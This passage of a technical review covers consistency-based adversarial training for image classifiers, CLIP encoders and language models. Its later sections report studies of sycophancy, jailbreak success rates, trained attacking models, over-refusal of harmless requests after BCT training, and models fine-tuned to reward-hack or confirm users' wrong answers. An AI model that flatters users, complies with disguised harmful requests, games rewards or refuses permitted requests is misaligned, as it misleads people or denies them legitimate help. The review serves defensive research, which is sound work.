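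An averaged teacher has the same architecture as its student and comes from the same training run, so it should be uncertain about roughly the images that the student can't yet fit. That would make it a safe teacher by this criterion, at least until the student starts to memorise those images. But the evidence on entropy has a gap, because a teacher that is uncertain about difficult images may be less confident about all images, and softer labels in general reduce robust overfitting. In Dong and colleagues' tests, ordinary label smoothing, which ignores the image, raised AutoAttack accuracy at the last checkpoint from 41.84% to 44.39%, about a third of the gain from temporal ensembling.

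## Training on unlabelled and generated images

Adversarially trained models resist attacks far better on their training images than on new ones, which suggests that they need more training images. Photographs are cheap to collect, but people must be paid to label them. A consistency term can use unlabelled photographs because KL(p||q) compares two of the model's predictions and does not use the true label.

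### Consistency without labels

*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) starts from the same bound on robust error as TRADES, in which only the natural error depends on labels. In adversarially trained models, natural error is the smaller part of the robust error.

Unsupervised adversarial training has two versions. The first, with "online targets", minimises KL(p||q) on unlabelled images. It treats p as a constant, as virtual adversarial training does, but uses a many-step attack instead of a single step. If the model misclassifies an unlabelled image, any correction has to come from what it learns on labelled ones.

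The second version, with "fixed targets", first trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images and uses it to predict a label for each unlabelled one. It then trains the robust model on perturbed copies of the unlabelled images, using cross-entropy with the predicted labels. UAT++, which combines the two versions, worked best.

Uesato and colleagues hid most of the labels in two standard datasets to measure how much the missing labels matter. The table gives robust accuracy under a 20-step attack.

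| Dataset | Labelled images only | UAT++ with unlabelled images | True labels for all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| SVHN, 1,000 labelled and 60,000 unlabelled | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |

The unlabelled images gave almost all the benefit of labelled ones. With many unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, fixed targets from an ordinary classifier did clearly better than online targets from the robust model being trained, probably because the ordinary classifier makes fewer mistakes on clean images.

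### Robust self-training

In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) developed a very similar method, robust self-training, at the same time. It also fills in the missing labels with an ordinary classifier's guesses, but then applies the TRADES loss to every image.

They also prove that this kind of training can work in a simple setting with two classes, each a cloud of points around its own centre. Learning a robust classifier there takes many more points than learning an ordinary one, but the additional points don't need labels. Their proof requires 72 times as many unlabelled points as the number of labelled points that would be enough, so it doesn't show that an unlabelled point is as useful as a labelled one.

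For CIFAR-10, both teams took extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection of web search results from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. Carmon and colleagues selected 500,000 of them using a classifier with an eleventh class for irrelevant pictures. Their WideResNet-28-10 reached 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% under the strongest attack they tried, compared with 84.9% and 55.4% for the original TRADES model. Ordinary training on the same extra images gave 96.4% clean accuracy but no robustness. Using a fifth of the extra images gave about half of the gain.

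Uesato and colleagues found that increasing the number of images from 200,000 to 500,000 lowered their model's clean accuracy from 85.85% to 78.34%, which they attribute to irrelevant images. Carmon and colleagues may have been able to use 500,000 successfully because their filter had a separate class for such images, which Uesato and colleagues' filter lacked.

The gain also depended on the attack. With 200,000 extra images and a 34-layer network, UAT++ led TRADES by 5.1 points under the 20-step attack, but by only 0.8 under MultiTargeted, a stronger attack that aims at each wrong class in turn. A 106-layer network increased the lead under MultiTargeted to 3.7 points.

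### When the guessed label is wrong

For an unlabelled image, the trainer can check only whether the model's prediction matches a guessed label, not whether it is correct. The image therefore looks correctly classified if the prediction and the guessed label are wrong in the same way, and misclassified if the prediction is right but the guessed label is wrong.

This matters more for MART than for TRADES, because MART uses the label to weight the consistency term. The next table applies the MART loss with β = 5 to the two examples used throughout. In both, the first class is the true one and the second is the wrong guess.

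| Image | Guess | Weight on the consistency term | Label loss | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, model wrong | Right | 0.80 | 4.20 | 0.29 |
| A, model wrong | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| B, model right | Right | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| B, model right | Wrong | 0.93 | 2.12 | 1.06 |

When the guess repeats the model's mistake on A, the total loss falls from 4.49 to 0.38, so training does little to correct it. When the guess is wrong on B, the consistency term becomes nearly ten times as large and helps preserve the model's correct answer, while the label loss pushes towards the wrong one. Under TRADES, the guess affects only the cross-entropy on the clean image, not the consistency term.

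Most disagreements are probably still mistakes by the robust model. The classifier that guessed the labels for Carmon and colleagues had a clean accuracy of about 96% on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.7% for the final robust model. That classifier is therefore right and the robust model wrong on at least 6.3% of test images, while the reverse is true on at most 4%. The guessed labels are likely to be less reliable on web images, though the filter favours images that are easy to classify.

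Wrong guesses also did surprisingly little damage in practice. Uesato and colleagues trained models to guess labels, with error rates from 7% to 48%. Robust accuracy barely changed as the error rate rose to 23%, and even at 48% the robust model was 6.3 points better than one trained without unlabelled images. Ordinary training was much more sensitive, and clean accuracy fell by about 0.78 points for each additional point of error. On SVHN, at a perturbation budget of 4/255, Carmon and colleagues compared guessed labels with true ones for 531,000 extra images. Robust accuracy was 86.0% with the guesses, 86.4% with the true labels and 75.3% without the extra images.

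Uesato and colleagues suggest that unlabelled images mainly teach the model to keep its predictions stable, which doesn't require correct labels. But none of these experiments used a loss like MART's, which gives extra weight to examples where the model's prediction differs from the label, so incorrect pseudo-labels may harm MART more.

### MART with 500,000 extra images

Wang and colleagues extended MART to unlabelled data in the same way. An ordinary classifier predicts the missing labels, and training minimises the MART loss summed over the labelled images plus the same loss summed over the unlabelled ones, weighted by γ. They compared the result with the two earlier methods on CIFAR-10.

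| Method | 100,000 extra images: clean | 100,000 extra images: PGD-20 | 500,000 extra images: clean | 500,000 extra images: PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAT++ | 86.04% | 59.41% | 86.21% | 62.76% |
| Robust self-training | 88.24% | 59.60% | 89.70% | 63.10% |
| MART | 86.68% | 61.88% | 86.30% | 65.04% |

(The network was WideResNet-34-8 with 100,000 images and WideResNet-28-10 with 500,000.)

MART leads by about two points under PGD-20 in both settings, but AutoAttack reverses the order. On the RobustBench list, Croce and colleagues report AutoAttack accuracies of 59.53% for the robust self-training model and 56.29% for the MART model, both with WideResNet-28-10. MART therefore trails by 3.2 points under AutoAttack, whereas it led by 1.9 points under PGD-20.

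The released MART model has a clean accuracy of 87.50% instead of the 86.30% in the paper, so it may come from a different run or checkpoint. That could account for some of the drop, but PGD also overestimated MART's robustness in the tests on labelled data alone.

Other training choices can matter as much as the choice between these two methods. Another entry on the list with the same architecture, also trained with extra data, reached 62.76%, more than three points above robust self-training.

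### Images from diffusion models

Researchers have since moved from web images to generated ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and can then generate any number of new ones by starting from pure noise. Many diffusion models accept a class as input, which can serve as the generated image's label. This label can also be wrong, for instance if the model produces a doglike animal when given the class "cat".

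As of May 2026, the best results at a budget of 8/255 among RobustBench's downloadable models were as follows.

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |

The first-place models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were both trained on generated images using the TRADES loss, with the same consistency weight on every image. The CIFAR-10 model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The CIFAR-100 model comes from DM-AT, a 2023 training recipe that Bartoldson's team built on. The top models still use the TRADES loss seven years after it appeared, and the 20-point improvement over the original CIFAR-10 model (53.08%) comes from other changes.

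### What data and compute contribute

Bartoldson and colleagues measured the effect of these other changes. They trained WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, using generators of seven different qualities. They then fitted a formula to the test loss:

loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. A, a, B and b are fitted constants that describe how quickly the loss falls as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and images. B and E depend on image quality, and E rises from 0.48 for images with a perfect quality score to 0.56 for images from one of the better generators.

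The fit suggested that the previous leader, a DM-AT model, was too large for the compute used to train it. With the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size on more images and raised AutoAttack accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. With more compute and 500 million training images, they reached the current best of 73.71%. A separate model trained only on generated images reached 71.7%, so the original CIFAR-10 photographs aren't essential.

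All these runs used TRADES with β = 5, so the three-point gain over the previous leader can't have come from a new loss. For the same reason, the study doesn't show how much a better loss would add. It covers only CIFAR-10, although *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that larger models also tend to be more robust on ImageNet.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. To find out why, three members of the research team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 perturbed test images that the best model had misclassified. They judged 727 of them invalid, meaning that the picture no longer clearly showed the labelled class and sometimes clearly showed another. If people classified all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy would be about 90.5%, close to the predicted limit. The study was small and its participants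 knew its purpose, but it suggests that part of the remaining error comes from the test itself.

Preliminary results in the same paper suggest that training attacks produce invalid images too. If so, the clean image's label can be wrong for its perturbed copy, and a consistency term would train the model to ignore a real change in the picture. Giving such an image extra weight would make this worse.

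### Changing the loss while holding the data fixed

A fair comparison of losses must use the same generated images for each. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) provides such a comparison on CIFAR-10, including the improved KL loss of Cui and colleagues and a new method, diffusion representation alignment (DRA). DRA trains the classifier so that its internal features for a perturbed image, after a learned conversion, match the features that a diffusion model computes for a noisy version of the clean image. Because the target comes from another network, it doesn't include the classifier's own mistake on the clean image.

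| Generated images and network | Baseline | Improved KL | DRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, WideResNet-34-10 | 55.27% | 57.15% | 57.71% |
| 1 million, WideResNet-28-10 | 63.35% | Not tested | 64.09% |
| 20 million, WideResNet-28-10 | 67.31% | 67.75% | 67.86% |

The improved KL loss raises AutoAttack accuracy by 1.9 points without generated images and by 0.4 with 20 million. Part of the first gain may come from weight perturbation, which Cui and colleagues used alongside the loss. Compared with a method that also uses weight perturbation, the gain was 0.9 points, still about twice the gain with 20 million images. With 20 million images, the improved loss also gives slightly lower clean accuracy than the baseline (92.16% compared with 92.44%).

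DRA's gain falls from 2.4 points to less than one. By contrast, going from 1 million to 20 million images raised the baseline by four points, though that run also trained for six times as long. Training length alone seems to matter less, since doubling it with 1 million images added only 0.6 points. DRA still helped at the largest scale, 50 million generated images with a vision transformer (a different kind of network), where it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03% and clean accuracy from 94.35% to 95.13%.

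Huang and colleagues did not test MART, ARoW or any other method that weights images by how badly the model classifies them. The improved KL loss comes closest, because its class averages limit the influence of individual mistakes. Its 0.4-point gain is weak evidence that the treatment of mistakes still matters, since the loss also differs from TRADES in other ways. These results therefore do not show whether weighting by misclassification helps when generated images are plentiful.

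The effect may be smaller with generated images. They tend to be easier to classify than real ones, so fewer of them should be misclassified. A model that sees each generated image only once or twice also has little chance to memorise it, and memorisation seems to be one of the main ways hard images cause harm.

Bartoldson and colleagues mixed in one original CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. Their best model was trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, so each of the 50,000 originals was used about 1,250 times. If hard images still cause harm in such a run, the harm probably comes from the originals, and a useful experiment would change the weights on only the originals.

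## Consistency training of vision-language and language models

Researchers also apply consistency training to large pretrained models. They usually train the model to respond to an altered input as a frozen copy of the original model responds to the clean input. The altered input is a perturbed image for a vision-language model, or a prompt with added text, such as a user's mistaken opinion, for a language model. In both cases, the model also learns to reproduce any mistake in the original response.

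### Fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder

CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, has an image encoder and a text encoder that turn images and phrases into vectors, called embeddings, in the same space. To classify an image, it compares the image's embedding with those of phrases such as "A photo of a cat" and chooses the phrase with the highest cosine similarity. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no training on those particular classes. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which describe images and answer questions about them, use CLIP's image encoder unchanged, so they share its vulnerability to perturbed images.

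Mao and colleagues (2023) introduced TeCoA, which is essentially plain adversarial training of the image encoder on ImageNet, with fixed text embeddings for the class names. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) identifies two problems with this. Training uses only the ImageNet classes, so it can distort the embeddings of everything else. The loss also uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of an embedding, so training can change the length arbitrarily, although LLaVA and OpenFlamingo depend on it.

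Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. For each image x it minimises

max over z, with |z − x| ≤ ε in every channel, of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

where φ is the encoder being trained and φ₀ is the original. Virtual adversarial training also treats the clean prediction as a constant, but its target changes as the model learns, while FARE's never does. The clean image is itself one of the allowed values of z, so a low loss also keeps the clean embedding close to the original one. LLaVA can therefore use the new encoder without retraining.

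Suppose the phrase for "cat" has the embedding (1, 0) and the phrase for "dog" has (0, 1). The original encoder gives a picture of a cat the embedding (0.6, 0.8), so CLIP classifies it as a dog. If an attack moves the embedding to (0.2, 0.98), FARE pulls it back towards (0.6, 0.8), which is still classified as "dog". If a different perturbation produced (0.8, 0.6), which is correctly classified as "cat", FARE would also pull that back towards the misclassified embedding. TeCoA would push both perturbed embeddings towards "cat".

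Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity between an image and any phrase can change by at most 2/‖φ₀(x)‖ times the distance the image's embedding moves from its original value, φ₀(x). If the original embedding has length 10 and moves by 0.5, no similarity changes by more than 0.1. They use this bound to explain why FARE preserves zero-shot accuracy, but it also applies to images the original model misclassifies. In this example, a wrong class that leads the correct one by more than 0.2 must stay ahead.

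### Results for FARE and TeCoA

Schlarmann and colleagues trained both methods on ImageNet with ten-step PGD. Two passes through the data were enough, and took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on 13 other datasets. They measured robust accuracy with the first two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

| Encoder and training budget | ImageNet, clean | Others, clean | Others, 2/255 | Others, 4/255 |
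|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE keeps about seven points more clean accuracy than TeCoA on the datasets other than ImageNet, at either training perturbation budget. TeCoA has higher clean accuracy on ImageNet, where it learned from the labels. It is also more accurate there under attack, with 44.3% against FARE's 33.3% when the encoders are both trained and attacked at 4/255.

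FARE's half-point lead in the last column comes almost entirely from PCAM, a medical dataset with two classes. The original CLIP scores 52.0% on it, barely better than guessing. The FARE encoder scores 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% under attack, about what a model that ignored the image would get, while TeCoA's score under attack falls to 44.0%. Without PCAM, the two methods are level at 4/255.

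The advantage is clearer inside LLaVA. On two captioning and two question-answering datasets, LLaVA with the original encoder averaged 76.2 on clean images and 1.0 under attack at 4/255. With encoders trained at 4/255, it averaged 65.0 on clean images and 26.3 under attack for FARE, and 55.2 and 24.0 for TeCoA. Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA output a particular sentence, testing six sentences on 25 images each. At 4/255, the attack always succeeded against the original encoder and never against the FARE or TeCoA encoder. This attack used 10,000 steps, and one with 500 steps was much less successful even against the original encoder.

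### Combining labels with the original model

Other methods keep TeCoA's label loss and add a consistency term. PMG-AFT, from *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024), ties the model's output to that of the frozen original. TGA-ZSR, from *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024), constrains the model's attention maps, which show the parts of the image that match the text. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey, describes both as ways to stop the weights from moving too far from their pretrained values. When the original model misclassifies a training image, the label loss at least opposes the mistake, whereas FARE has no such correction.

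The TGA-ZSR paper reports that its method's robust accuracy is 23.84 points higher than FARE's and its clean accuracy 3.41 points lower. Such comparisons depend heavily on the training settings. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that TeCoA improves with FARE's settings, and that TGA-ZSR, originally trained on the much smaller Tiny ImageNet, does worse when the same set-up is used on ImageNet. *AGFT* (2026) therefore retuned the learning rate for TGA-ZSR before comparing the method with others.

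Robustness also depends on the training data. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) tested an ImageNet-trained PMG-AFT model with ten-step PGD at 1/255. Robust accuracy was 39.42% on ImageNet but averaged 19.66% on four variants with the same classes and different kinds of picture. Part of the drop is because the variants are harder. But a model trained on web images and their captions scored lower on ImageNet (31.15%) and higher on the variants (20.64%), so some of PMG-AFT's robustness was evidently specific to its training data.

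In October 2026, *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* compared clean accuracy after training on captioned web images. FARE and PMG-AFT both beat TeCoA on nearly every dataset, and FARE beat PMG-AFT on most. In the most extreme case, the scores were 44.43% for TeCoA, 53.82% for PMG-AFT, 67.43% for FARE and 69.39% for the paper's own method. Staying close to the original model therefore still seems to be a good way to preserve clean accuracy when the training data is no longer ImageNet.

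### Training a language model to ignore a cue

Language models often change a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one, a habit known as sycophancy. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, treat this as a failure of consistency. Their method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), has three steps:

1. The model answers a plain question, usually with written reasoning.
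2. The trainer adds a cue to the question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B.
3. The model trains on the altered question, with its own earlier response as the target.

The loss is −ln q(response), where q is now the probability the model gives the response after the altered prompt. Its average over many sampled responses is the cross-entropy between the clean and altered predictions, the same term as in stability training but with the clean prediction held fixed. BCT has no perturbation budget and does not search for the most damaging cue.

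Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 such examples, mixed with an equal number of ordinary instructions. They chose the suggested answer at random, so it was sometimes right. They measured how much more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. They trained the control model on its own responses to questions without cues.

| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
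|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two options changes | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of eight cues not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

BCT nearly eliminated the effect of the cue it trained on and removed about a third of the average effect of the other cues. It did not reduce the effect of option order, perhaps because there is no added text to ignore. Accuracy on plain questions fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, about the same as for the control. On tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistake, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, so the model also became somewhat worse at following text it should have followed.

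### Matching activations and resisting jailbreaks

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner et al., 2025) compares BCT with a new method, activation consistency training (ACT). ACT trains the network to match its internal activations on the altered prompt to the original model's activations on the plain one. Its loss is the squared distance between the two sets of activations, averaged over all layers and over the tokens that both prompts share at the end. FARE's loss is similar, but FARE compares only the final embedding and trains on the worst perturbation it can find.

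The two methods worked about equally well against sycophancy. For Gemma 3 27B, the share of questions on which the model resisted a wrong suggestion rose from 67.8% to 79.5% with BCT and 80.1% with ACT. Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 86.0% and reached 89.2% with BCT and 86.7% with ACT.

The result was different for jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request so that the model answers it. Irpan and colleagues trained the models to refuse the disguised request as they refused the direct one. They measured attack success on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, and tested for unnecessary refusals on XSTest and WildJailbreak, which contain harmless requests that look harmful.

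| Model and training | Successful attacks, ClearHarm | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B, original | 71.3% | 74.4% | 93.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B, ACT | 13.5% | 75.6% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B, BCT | 3.5% | 72.1% | 90.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B, original | 76.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, ACT | 56.3% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, BCT | 11.0% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
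| Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | 67.8% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT | 52.2% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT | 2.9% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

BCT stops far more attacks, but it also makes Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. The two harmless sets have only 86 and 105 requests, so differences of a few points mean little, but this difference is too large to be chance. Every training target was a refusal, which probably taught the model to refuse more often. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would fix this, but did not test it.

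### Later tests of BCT and ACT

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah et al., 2026) tested BCT and ACT on five open models and added versions that match other internal quantities. Matching attention patterns worked best against the sycophancy cues, removing about 98% of their effect. It also helped most against jailbreaks, though its lead over ACT was within the margin of error. None of the internal methods worked when the attacker could write the beginning of the model's reply, but BCT reduced the success rate of that attack to zero.

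*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto et al., 2026) argues that BCT trains models to memorise the wording of its fixed targets. In the paper's alternative, the model being trained responds to the altered prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model scores each token of that response given the plain prompt. This minimises KL(q||p) instead of KL(p||q), where q is the trained model's distribution and p is the frozen model's. Averaged over three models, the rate of sycophantic answers fell from 15.4% to 11.2% with BCT and to 8.1% with the new method.

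Han and colleagues also trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. BCT reduced successful attacks on Qwen3-4B to zero on a fixed set of jailbreaks, but the trained attacker succeeded on about 12% of the harmful behaviours it had not trained on. The attacker trained against the new method still had no success. (The paper's abstract gives a lower average resistance for BCT than its detailed results do.) As with image classifiers, testing only with fixed attacks can miss a weakness. BCT training against jailbreaks also reduced gpt-oss-20b's accuracy to below 10% on three general benchmarks, a much worse side effect than any Irpan and colleagues reported.

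In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 1,213 questions with four methods: BCT, ACT, attention matching and a reinforcement-learning method from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), which rewards the model for giving the suggested answer equally often with and without the cue. All four reduced the effect of the training cue, which always came before the question. When the same cue came after the answer options, its effect usually fell much less. When it came at the end of the prompt, ACT and attention matching reduced its effect by less than a tenth.

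### When the clean response is wrong

Gupta and colleagues also tested cues that suggest the correct answer. On questions the models got wrong without a cue, such a cue acts like a perturbation that corrects a misclassified example. Before training, the models accepted the correct suggestion on more than half of these questions. Training reduced the influence of correct and wrong suggestions by about the same amount, with differences of −2 to +7 percentage points. Consistency training therefore removed helpful answer changes along with harmful ones, as the TRADES penalty can on example A.

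Wrong targets were common in this experiment, since only 45% of Gemma's clean answers and 53% of Llama's were correct. Gupta and colleagues therefore tried a version of BCT that uses the true labels. It keeps correct targets, replaces a wrong target with the right answer if the cue gives that answer, and drops the remaining questions. They hoped the model would learn to follow good suggestions and resist bad ones.

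After training with the corrected version of BCT, Gemma followed correct cues more often than after ordinary BCT, but it also followed wrong cues more often. The fall in following correct cues was 1.06 times the fall in following wrong ones, compared with 1.26 times for ordinary BCT. Neither version met Gupta and colleagues' threshold for a selective method, which was a ratio of one half or less. On Llama, the corrected version did not clearly reduce the influence of wrong cues.

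The correction also changed the training set in other ways, so this result doesn't show that wrong targets are harmless. By their figures, it left roughly 690 of Gemma's 1,213 questions and raised the share with a correct cue from a fifth to about a third, so following the cue gave the right answer more often. To tell good cues from bad ones, the model would also have needed to recognise the right answer to questions it had got wrong. The comparison measures the influence of cues, so it doesn't show whether better targets would improve answers to questions without them.

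The other studies offer less direct evidence. FARE uses every image, whatever class the original CLIP would assign it. Chua and colleagues did not filter their targets either, and they consider it an advantage that BCT does not need correct answers. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused when they were direct but answered when they were disguised. They did not compare this with unfiltered training. They describe no similar filter for sycophancy, where the target was the model's answer to each plain question.

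Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned open models to have particular faults and then applied consistency training. In models that had learned to confirm users' wrong answers, BCT increased this behaviour by 10.0 percentage points on average and ACT by 18.8. Africa and Mani attribute the difference from Irpan and colleagues' results to the clean responses, which often contained the fault themselves. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because their example of a plain prompt contains no user opinion for the model to agree with.

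Other faults became less common, including reward hacking, which fell by 48.5 points with BCT and 55.2 with ACT. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens a fault that appears reliably across prompts and weakens one that appears only under some conditions. The same may be true of misclassified images, where a mistake on only a few versions of an image could disappear more easily than one on nearly all of them.

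Taking targets from another model has risks here too. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on responses from the much older GPT-3.5, its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. It scored 89.1% when trained on its own responses. Africa and Mani applied five other consistency methods to a reward-hacking model, replacing up to half of the targets with another model's responses. Responses from the original instruction-tuned model of the same size reduced reward hacking further, while responses from a model nearly nine times as large made the training less effective.
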